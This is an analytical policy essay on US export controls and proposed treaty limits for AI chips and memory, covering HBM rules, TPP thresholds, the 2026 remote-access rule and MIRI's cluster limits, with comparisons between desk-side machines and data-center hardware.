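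CXMT reportedly began mass production of LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, this summer (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026). CXMT's high profits give it more money to expand into LPDDR6 and HBM (Wang, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, 2026). HBM is proving harder, and in late November no Chinese company was making it in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, ships its own HBM but doesn't say who manufactures it. CXMT has reportedly started trial production of HBM3e and could reach mass production in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*).

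### The December 2024 control on HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said it wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. Its control requires a license to send HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The bureau normally denies the license if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of those places, and normally grants it otherwise.

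The rule identifies HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

Memory requires a license if its bandwidth density exceeds 2GB per second per square millimeter, as every HBM stack in production at the time did. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose density because a limit on bandwidth per stack would have let chipmakers avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The full definition, in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers any DRAM above the threshold, whatever the product is called and whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

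The next table applies the formula to the three kinds of memory. The areas are assumptions based on typical package sizes, since manufacturers don't always publish them. The assumed LPDDR5X package measures 14 by 12.4 millimeters.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Assumed area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which it would reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 1,000GB/s | 110mm² | 9.1 | 500mm² |
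| GDDR7 | 112GB/s | 168mm² | 0.67 | 56mm² |
| LPDDR5X | 77GB/s | 174mm² | 0.44 | 38mm² |

LPDDR5X reaches less than a quarter of the threshold for bandwidth density. The exact package size hardly matters, because to reach the threshold a manufacturer would have to fit all 64 lines and their memory into a square about 6 millimeters wide. LPDDR6 won't reach it soon either, since even at 14.4Gb per second per line, the density would rise only to about 0.66 gigabytes per second per square millimeter in a package of the same size.

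HBM already packaged with a processor is exempt if the package's main function is processing. The bureau judges such a chip by its TPP and performance density instead. A stack attached only to a small control chip still counts as HBM, so exporters cannot avoid the rule by adding such a chip. The control therefore affects companies that want to build AI chips and does not cover finished computers. A DGX Station bound for China would need a license because of its TPP of 60,000, whatever memory it used.

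The control also has an exception for American and allied companies that have their chips assembled in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* limits this to stacks with bandwidth below 3.3GB per second per square millimeter. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the assembly plant. If the plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its allies, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% must be resolved before further shipments.

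The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* leaves open how strict the limit of 3.3GB per second per square millimeter is, because it has no figure for the area of a stack. For a stack of 110 square millimeters, the limit is about 360GB per second. Stacks of HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016, reached about 300GB per second, so the exception probably covers only old memory.

US rules also treat HBM as a sign that a chip is for AI. When a contract manufacturer exports an advanced processor for a designer without special approval, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-center chip. Under the 2025 text, one way to rebut this is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

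The HBM control is still in force. In November 2026 the bureau added a license requirement for chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, but the requirement does not cover standalone HBM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule narrows the ways manufacturers can rebut the data-center presumption. A temporary general license from 2024, which lets some companies keep using Chinese suppliers and assembly plants, expires for HBM on December 31, 2026.

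Two years after the control began, China still has no volume production of HBM, which is what the bureau wanted. But HBM is difficult to make even without export controls, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the control caused.

### What an HBM line would catch and miss

A rule for finished machines could cover every chip with HBM and exempt the rest. It would cover the H100, the H200 and the B300, which read memory 2.8 to 6.7 times as fast as an M5 Ultra. It would also clearly cover the DGX Station, regardless of its case or external ports.

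Such a rule would be hard to design around at the highest bandwidths. A chipmaker that wanted to match a B300's bandwidth with LPDDR5X would need about 104 packages, with a total area of 18,000 square millimeters, compared with less than 900 for eight HBM stacks. The processor would also need enough room along its edges for more than 6,600 data lines.

At lower speeds, other memory can replace HBM. The M5 Ultra reaches 1,200GB per second with LPDDR5X, and the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card reaches 1,792GB per second with GDDR7. Nvidia's original A100, a data-center chip from 2020, read its HBM at 1,555GB per second. An HBM rule would cover the A100 but exempt the RTX Pro 6000, whose memory is faster. Apple advertises "high-bandwidth unified memory", but it is not HBM in the technical or the legal sense.

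Consumer hardware has also used HBM. AMD's Radeon VII, a $699 gaming card from 2019, had 16GB of it, with a bandwidth of about 1,000GB per second. Gaming cards have since gone back to GDDR because it is cheaper, but a manufacturer could return to HBM if prices fell. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2024 that HBM might end up in consumer electronics of no concern for advanced AI.

### Data-center chips without HBM

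Some data-center cards, such as the L40S and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, already use GDDR. In 2025 three large chipmakers announced more specialized products without HBM, all for running models rather than training them.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip with 128GB of GDDR7 meant for prefill, where memory bandwidth matters less. Nvidia seems to have changed the plan since. Schilling reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the chip should now arrive in early 2027 with HBM4, so it is no longer good evidence that data centers are moving away from HBM.

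Qualcomm's AI200, announced in October 2025 for release in 2026, has 768GB of LPDDR memory on each card, 50% more than the largest Mac Studio has.

Intel's chip, code-named Crescent Island, is the most useful comparison with a desk-side machine. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) presents it as an air-cooled 350-watt card for running AI agents in data centers. Intel's own card has 160GB of LPDDR5X memory, and other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480GB. The designers chose this memory mainly to hold long contexts and many users' key-value caches. A 32MB cache on the chip reduces how often the processor reads from the LPDDR5X.

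Intel launched the GPU D-Series in October 2026. The D-270 version gets its bandwidth from 1,280 data lines (Killian, 2026, *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*), a quarter more than the M5 Ultra should have at the same line speed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives the bandwidth as 1.5TB per second and the peak speed as 1.3 petaflops on 8-bit numbers.

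| | Intel D-270 | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for | data centers | desks |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X |
| Largest memory | 480GB | 512GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,500GB/s | 1,200GB/s |
| Approximate TPP | 10,400 | 1,800 |

A rule based on the type or amount of memory could not reasonably separate these two products. A bandwidth limit could, but only if it were set within a narrow gap that Apple's next chip may close. TPP separates them easily because their arithmetic performance differs by a factor of almost six.

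The shortage of HBM may push more companies toward designs without it. Nvidia was testing versions of its coming Rubin Ultra chip with much less memory because HBM was so scarce, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). A legal penalty on HBM would give companies another reason to switch for any product that can manage with 1,000 or 2,000GB per second.

### Counting all memory bandwidth together

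The export rule of January 2026 applies the same bandwidth measure to every type of DRAM. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package. The definition lists HBM and GDDR as examples, but LPDDR also counts because it is DRAM. Data arriving over a link from another machine counts separately as interconnect bandwidth, so four clustered Macs count as four chips with 1,200GB per second each, rather than one chip with 4,800GB per second.

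The next table compares the memory bandwidth of chips and machines with the rule's limit of 6,500GB per second. The bureau cites AMD's MI325X, a data-center chip, as an example of a chip below that limit.

| Chip or machine | Memory type | Total DRAM bandwidth | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Strix Halo | LPDDR5X | 256GB/s | 4% |
| DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | 273GB/s | 4% |
| M5 Max | LPDDR5X | 614GB/s | 9% |
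| M5 Ultra | LPDDR5X | 1,200GB/s | 18% |
| Intel D-270 | LPDDR5X | 1,500GB/s | 23% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 1,792GB/s | 28% |
| H100 | HBM3 | 3,350GB/s | 52% |
| H200 | HBM3e | 4,800GB/s | 74% |
| MI325X | HBM3e | 6,000GB/s | 92% |
| DGX Station | HBM3e and LPDDR5X | at least 7,100GB/s | at least 109% |
| B300 | HBM3e | 8,000GB/s | 123% |

Every desk-side machine except the DGX Station has memory bandwidth far below the limit. If Apple kept raising bandwidth by half every eighteen months, a Mac Studio would take about six years to reach it. The limit separates the H200 from newer data-center chips, and the bureau didn't set it to separate consumer hardware from data-center hardware. To cover the H100 as well, the limit would have to be about half as high.

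The definition would still be useful for such a limit because it measures how fast memory supplies data to the processor, which largely determines how fast a model can produce text. A maker also couldn't escape the limit by switching from HBM to GDDR. Its weakness, shared by any bandwidth limit, is that a data-center card like Intel's can have hardly more bandwidth than a desktop computer.

### The memory shortage of 2026

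Memory makers produce HBM and LPDDR in the same factories. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM3e takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each large order for data-center chips leaves less memory for everything else. According to 3DTested, the market research firm TrendForce predicted in February 2026 that DRAM contract prices would rise 90 to 95% in a single quarter, up from its earlier forecast of 55 to 60%.

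Apple responded by withdrawing its largest memory options. In March, MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple had removed the 512GB Mac Studio from its store. Buyers who wanted 256GB instead of 96GB now had to pay an extra $2,000, which was $400 more than before. By early May, Apple had also dropped the 256GB version and the 32GB and 64GB versions of the Mac mini, its smaller desktop (MacRumors, *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options*, 2026). Customers had to wait 9 to 10 weeks for the remaining Mac Studios.

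| Date | Largest Mac Studio on sale | Extra cost over 96GB |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 512GB | $4,000 |
| March 2026 | 256GB | $2,000 |
| May 2026 | 96GB | – |
| September 2026 | 256GB | – |
| Since late October 2026 | 512GB | $15,500 |

The same additional 416GB now costs about $37 per gigabyte, almost four times as much as in 2025, when it cost less than $10. Apple may also have raised its margin, so the cost of the memory chips may have risen less than the price of the upgrade.

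Demand from AI users made the shortage worse. On an earnings call at the end of April, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, partly attributed the shortage to people buying desktop Macs to run AI agents and other tools, according to Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026). Tom's Hardware traces much of the rush to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular early in the year, and reports that delivery times grew from six days to six weeks.

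For most buyers, supply limited these machines in 2026 far more than law did. The HBM control doesn't apply to their memory, and their bandwidth is far below the limit in the January rule. But for almost eight months, nobody could order a new 512GB Mac from Apple. In early summer, a new Mac Studio had at most 96GB of memory, which is enough for gpt-oss-120b but too little for DeepSeek-V3, even at 2 bits per parameter.

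A memory shortage is a poor substitute for a rule, though, because it affects film editors as much as anyone running a large model. Buyers with enough money can now get the 512GB version again, and the shortage encourages memory makers to build more factories. It also did not affect the 512GB machines Apple had already sold, and their owners could still connect several of them.

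## How US export rules separate consumer chips from data-center chips

The main US export control on processors depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, how much silicon it needs to do so, and whether it was designed or marketed for data centers. Memory is not a criterion. The data-center criterion keeps most desk-side machines out of the licensing system.

The relevant export control is entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, the catalog of goods for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires export licenses. BIS set the entry's current thresholds in October 2023.

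### The tests in entry 3A090

An exporter starts by calculating the chip's total processing performance (TPP). Under the export-control entry, this is the sum of the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, so a separate AI unit counts along with the graphics processor. The exporter uses the highest peak speed given in the maker's manual or brochure.

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not covered, and one at 4,800 or above always is. Between those thresholds, coverage depends on performance density, or TPP per square millimeter. Only logic dies with modern "non-planar" transistors count toward the area. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and a die of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.

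The third test is whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The table shows how the three tests combine.

| TPP | Performance density | Chip designed or marketed for data centers | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | license | license, with an exception available |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | license | not covered |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | license, with an exception available | not covered |
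| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | license, with an exception available | not covered |
| anything lower | – | not covered | not covered |

The density test makes it expensive to design a data-center chip that escapes the control. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and uses a die as large as the H100's, which gives a density of 2.9. It therefore stayed just under two of the limits, but Nvidia had to spend a full H100's worth of silicon on about 15% of its arithmetic. (In April 2025 the government required licenses for the H20 anyway, outside this entry.)

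Performance density doesn't matter for a gaming chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card, and its RTX 4070 Ti gaming card use the same chip design, with an area of about 295 square millimeters. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of 6.6, so it needs a license for export to China. The RTX 4070 Ti doesn't need one, although its TPP is about 2,560, a third higher.

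The exclusion also extends to whole computers. Other entries on the list cover computers and circuit boards because of the chips inside them, but under a note to 3A090, an excluded chip doesn't count for those entries either. They therefore don't cover a Mac Studio as long as its processor is excluded.

Consumer chips at or above 4,800 remain on the list, but a seller may be able to use a license exception instead of applying for a license. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, applies to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The seller notifies BIS at least 25 days before the export, and BIS either allows the export or asks for a license application. A companion exception for less sensitive destinations requires no advance notice.

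### Which desk-side machines the entry covers

The next table applies the tests to a sale to China. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second without sparsity, so Nvidia's advertised figures are halved where they include sparsity. Performance density is calculated using a chip area of 608.5 square millimeters for the RTX 4090 cards and 750 for the RTX 5090 cards and the RTX Pro 6000.

| Chip or machine | Speed × bit length | TPP | Performance density | Status for China |
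|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Strix Halo | 59 × 16 + 50 × 8 | about 1,350 (estimate) | – | not covered |
| DGX Spark | 500 × 4 | 2,000 | – | not covered |
| M5 Ultra | 110 × 16 + 76 × 8 | about 2,400 (estimate) | – | not covered |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 × 8 | 4,708 | 7.7 | not covered |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 | not covered |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | license or exception |
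| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 | license or exception |
| RTX Pro 6000 Workstation | 2,015 × 4 | 8,060 | 10.7 | license, probably with an exception available |
| DGX Station | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | – | license, normally refused |

Two of these figures are estimates because the makers don't publish everything the formula requires. For Strix Halo, the first term is calculated from the graphics processor's core count and clock speed, and the second is AMD's published speed for the separate AI unit. For the M5 Ultra, roughly 1,800 of the total comes from the graphics processor, for which Apple publishes no absolute speed. The rest assumes that each of its two AI units is as fast as the M4's, the last one for which Apple published a speed. Neither total includes the main processor's cores, which would add a little.

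Strix Halo is the only machine in the table that would probably fall outside the control even if AMD sold it for data centers. The DGX Spark's TPP is high enough for the density test to apply. At a TPP of 2,000, a data-center chip is covered if its dies total less than 625 square millimeters, and the Spark's two dies probably total less than that. The Spark's exclusion therefore depends on Nvidia neither designing nor marketing its chip for data centers.

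The RTX Pro 6000 is harder to classify. Nvidia sells the Workstation Edition as a desktop product but also sells a Server Edition with the same chip design. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits rather than finished cards, and it doesn't specify whether selling one version for data centers affects how the others are classified. If each version counts separately, an exporter can use the exception for the workstation card but not for the server card.

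A chip loses the consumer treatment if it is designed or marketed for data centers. The B300 in the DGX Station is therefore excluded, even though it sits in a desktop case.

Whether the export rules restrict a machine has little to do with how large a model it can run. An RTX 4090 with 24GB of memory needs a license or an exception, while a Mac Studio with 512GB needs neither, although only the Mac can hold DeepSeek-V3. The rules make some sense as a limit on training, which depends heavily on arithmetic, but as a limit on who can run large models, they cover the wrong machine.

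### How the RTX 4090 came under the control

BIS set the threshold at 4,800 in October 2022, just below the TPP of the A100, the strongest chip Nvidia had been selling in quantity. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, exceeded 4,800 but needed no license for China until BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023.

BIS created the notification exception in the same rule, but Nvidia still stopped offering the card in China. In December 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090 D there, with another 11% of the graphics cores switched off. This brought the TPP to 4,708, about 2% below the limit. It is hard to know how often sellers have used the exception instead, because the law requires BIS to keep much of its licensing information confidential.

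The next-generation RTX 5090 D has as many graphics cores as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI arithmetic by 29%, to a TPP of 4,750. This affects games much less than removing cores does, which suggests that a TPP limit need not slow games much if the maker designs for it. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the card with a version with lower memory bandwidth and 24GB of memory instead of 32GB. The TPP stayed the same, so 3A090 can't have been the reason for that change.

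Both D cards have a performance density above 5.92. If Nvidia marketed them for data centers, each would need a license, with no exception available. Some ended up in data centers anyway, such as the rebuilt 48GB cards that the Chinese company AutoDL rented out. The entry refers to how a chip was designed and marketed, so a customer who uses it for something else doesn't change its classification.

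### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

The effect of a license requirement depends on the policy for granting licenses. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications for China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second.

BIS seems to have set the TPP limit around AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips it gives as examples. That chip performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 20,900, just below the limit.

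The exporter must also meet conditions that protect American buyers. The chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

Besides the laboratory tests, the rule requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that prohibited users can't access the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

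The RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 are all below the two technical limits, but the policy's other conditions, such as screening remote users, suit a company buying chips for a data center. A computer shop in Shanghai can't screen the remote users of every graphics card it sells. In practice, the policy makes it easier to send China an H200, which has three times the total processing performance (TPP) of an RTX 4090, but does little for someone who wants to buy the gaming card.

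Oddly, the easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data center in another country, BIS would still presume that it should refuse the export. A DGX Station is above both limits, so the refusal policy applies to it in either place.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers

Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting time on chips in other countries. BIS had long considered this legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which held that export rules don't cover cloud computing as such. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

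A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026). It requires a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries.

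Dividing by 15,840 gives about 760 H100-equivalents. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, they would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule thus allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for serious research, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the threshold is meant to prevent chips from being used at a scale that can train or run advanced models. BIS will consider license applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it doesn't think they pose the same security threat.

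The threshold can apply to several data centers together. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers later changes. For example, if an operator fills a data center with chips for local customers and then rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

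Whether an individual chip is legal now depends partly on what else is in the building and who is renting the chip. This helps a regulator who wants to leave private owners alone. Nobody has 760 H100-equivalents at home, so the threshold exempts private owners without the regulator having to decide what counts as a consumer product. It also exempts small data centers, whatever chips they use.

But the rule still depends on the older chip test, because it covers only chips and computers classified under 3A090 and related entries. The table shows how many of each would reach the threshold.

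| Chip or machine | TPP | Number needed for 12,000,000 TPP | Covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 or DGX Station | 60,000 | 200 | yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 758 | yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | yes |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 2,549 | no |
| M5 Ultra | about 2,400 | about 5,000 | no |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 6,000 | no |

An operator could apparently rent 6,000 DGX Sparks to a Chinese company without a license. This would be an unattractive way to use the gap in the rules, because the machines would cost $24 million at the launch price and their slow links would make them poor at training. The RTX 4090 D is a more realistic choice, since companies in China already rent out such cards.

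Operators can also try to stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether regulators might count them as one, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Two unconnected sites with 700 H100-equivalents each would both be under the limit. A customer who rented both could still combine them for training that needs little communication between sites, though it isn't clear whether BIS would then treat them as linked.

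The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that BIS had never enforced. BIS no longer requires licenses everywhere for the strongest category of chips, but it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries where it does, because buyers there might pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

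### Location checks and consumer cards

Export licenses can't show where a chip goes after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. For example, a chip could answer a signed message from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometers away.

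As introduced, the bill covers chips classified under 3A090 and computers under the matching entries. It has no separate exemption for consumer products, but 3A090 already excludes consumer chips with a total processing performance below 4,800, so Macs, Strix Halo machines and the DGX Spark would not need location checks. The RTX 5090 would need them because it is still classified under 3A090, even though a license exception lets sellers export it without applying for a license.

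The bill would therefore bring back the privacy problem that exempting consumer machines is supposed to avoid, because a gamer in another country could own a card that reports roughly where it is. Exempting cards that qualify for the license exception would solve this, but it would also exempt the gaming cards that Chinese workshops rebuild for servers, which are among the consumer products an enforcement agency would most like to locate.

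### Arguments over the marketing test

BIS says it wants its controls to be "as focused as possible" and not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade. The marketing test helps with both. A customs officer can't tell an RTX 5090 from an L40S by TPP, but can do so from their product pages without knowing anything about chip design. The test also means BIS doesn't have to set a new threshold every time gaming cards improve.

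The marketing test is harder to abuse than it may seem, because a company that wants to sell large numbers of chips to data centers has to market them to data centers. That requires brochures, partnerships with server makers and support engineers, all of which leave evidence. A maker could design a server chip and call it a gaming product, but the rule also applies to chips "designed" for data centers, which covers that case, at least in principle.

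The test still relies heavily on the seller. Entry 3A090 doesn't define "designed or marketed" or "datacenter", and it doesn't specify whose marketing counts. If Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 D only to gamers but an unrelated company advertises servers that use it, the entry doesn't make clear whether the chip has been marketed for data centers. The performance calculation also starts with the maker's own claims, and Apple doesn't publish the claims an outsider would need to check the result.

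BIS is much less trusting in the part of the entry that requires contract manufacturers to presume an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip. The basic limit for rebutting that presumption is 30 billion transistors. Apple's previous top chip, the M3 Ultra, had 184 billion, so a Mac's processor looks like a data-center chip by that measure.

Apple's own datasheet is enough to rebut the presumption because Apple is one of 33 chip designers that BIS approved in January 2025. AMD, Nvidia and MediaTek are also on the list. A small designer without approval can't rely on its datasheet in the same way. BIS can suspend or revoke approval, so a company that describes a chip falsely could lose far more than one shipment.

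The industry mostly complains that the rules cover too much. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed quotas on "both data center and consumer products", regardless of how customers used them or how many they connected. BIS has since withdrawn that rule, but part of the objection still applies to 3A090, which covers even a single RTX 5090 for a gamer in China.

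Companies have also complained that the rules are too complex. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that small firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales to be safe. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090. BIS's own drafting errors give the commenter some support. In April 2024 it had to correct a citation to the wrong paragraph of its regulations. In February 2025 it corrected a table in 3A090 that had applied a license requirement to everything except the strongest category of chips, when BIS had meant the requirement to apply only to that category.

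The ceiling of 4,800 limits what a company can gain by describing a chip misleadingly, because every chip above it is subject to at least some of the entry's requirements. But BIS hasn't raised the ceiling since 2022, and consumer chips keep getting faster. The M5 Ultra reaches about half the ceiling. Its large gain over the M3 Ultra came mostly from new matrix-multiplication units in the graphics cores, which Apple can't add a second time. If each later generation is 50% faster than the last, a Mac Studio would still reach 4,800 in two generations. Apple would then have to notify BIS before exporting the machine to China, or slow it down as Nvidia did with its gaming cards, unless BIS raised the ceiling first.

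## Limits on the total computing power held in one place

The November 2026 export rule adds up only the part of a data center's computing power that serves customers from China and other embargoed countries. Some treaty proposals would limit the total for everyone. The most complete comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for the United States and China to adopt first and other countries to join. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

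The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models, however much training those took, but could use at most 10²³ operations to train them further.

The draft also limits hardware, because nobody can count the operations in a training run they don't know about. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is a TPP of 253,440. (The current text gives 253,184 because of a slight difference in rounding the H100's speed.) The owner must keep such a cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements can show what the chips are doing. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data center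 and use them remotely.

In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, on memory, so a cluster is now also covered if it has more than 1,280GB of "accelerator memory", the total for 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that with only the computing limit, developers could have spread a banned run over many clusters that were each below it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends combining such limits with chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

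### Why the authors chose 16

The number follows from the training thresholds. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them sustain half that speed, they need

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds

or 7.3 days to reach the threshold for monitoring. The banned 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. An owner just below the limit could therefore train small models freely, but would find a banned run impractically slow.

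Scher and colleagues also wanted to avoid restricting private owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues' other reason for not setting the limit lower is that smaller clusters are harder to find.

The draft mentions that the limit could later drop from 16 to eight H100-equivalents. Scher (2025) had already put the line at eight in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from a few months earlier.

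### Which chips count together

Under MIRI's definition, chips form one cluster if they are physically in the same place, if the links between machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links in AI data centers but faster than almost any home internet connection.

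Desk-side machines exceed that speed with a single cable. Thunderbolt 5 is about three times as fast, the DGX Spark's network port is eight times as fast, and even the USB4 port on a Strix Halo machine is faster. Machines that work together count as one cluster at any link speed, so using slower cables wouldn't change how they are counted.

The joint-work condition also applies to computers that volunteers connect over the internet. In the dashboard snapshot of the Pluralis-8B training run, the 61 connected machines had a combined computing power of about 29 H100-equivalents. The draft would have treated them as one covered cluster, even though they were in many places. The draft uses the word "workloads" rather than "AI workloads", so read literally it could also cover Folding@home's protein simulations.

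The same-place condition may be the broadest of the three. One of the draft's examples is three H100 servers in the same building, which suggests that a building counts as one place. A gaming café with fifty RTX 4090s would then exceed the limit even if every PC were running a game. This is clearly unintended, but excluding the café would require a narrower definition of an AI chip or of "co-located".

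### How many desk-side machines reach the limits

The next table gives the smallest number of machines needed to exceed each limit. The figures for the two Apple chips and Strix Halo are based on estimated speeds. The memory column assumes that all memory available to the graphics processor counts toward the limit.

| Machine | H100-equivalents each | Machines to exceed the computing limit | Machines to exceed the memory limit |
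|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 128GB | about 0.08 | about 210 | 11 |
| AMD Strix Halo, 128GB | about 0.09 | about 190 | 11 |
| DGX Spark, 128GB | 0.13 | 127 | 11 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 512GB | about 0.15 | about 106 | 3 |
| RTX 4090, rebuilt, 48GB | 0.33 | 48 | 27 |
| RTX 5090, 32GB | 0.42 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX Pro 6000, 96GB | 0.51 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Station, 748GB | 3.8 | 5 | 2 |
| H100, 80GB | 1 | 17 | 17 |

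Ordinary owners would be well below the computing limit. Reaching it would take 127 Sparks, which would cost about $508,000 at launch prices, close to the price of 16 H100s. Thirty-eight RTX 5090 gaming cards would also reach it, and a small animation studio could own that many. They would have cost $76,000 at the launch price, though about $323,000 at October's prices.

Four DGX Stations come to 15.2 H100-equivalents, just below the computing limit, and five exceed it. This count uses the chip's unusually high 4-bit speed. The draft defines an H100-equivalent at 16-bit precision, and at that precision it would take about seven stations to exceed the limit. The draft doesn't specify which precision to use when the results differ.

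The memory limit, by contrast, affects even small groups of desk-side machines. Three 512GB Mac Studios exceed it, although together they have less than half an H100-equivalent of computing power. The four Macs that can hold Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, would have to move to a monitored facility. On a literal reading, eleven 128GB laptops in one office would have to move too.

This is probably an accident of drafting. MIRI set the limit with data-center chips in mind. An H100 has 80GB of memory per H100-equivalent of computing power, while the largest Mac Studio has about 3,400GB. The treaty text doesn't define "accelerator memory", but MIRI's post describes the change as a limit on "high-bandwidth memory" (HBM). If only HBM counts, the limit doesn't affect Macs, Sparks or graphics cards. The DGX Station would count for 252GB, and it would take six of them to exceed the limit.

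### Loose chips and the definition of an AI chip

Chips outside covered clusters may stay where they are, as long as their owners don't combine them into larger clusters, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent to detect when someone assembles a new cluster.

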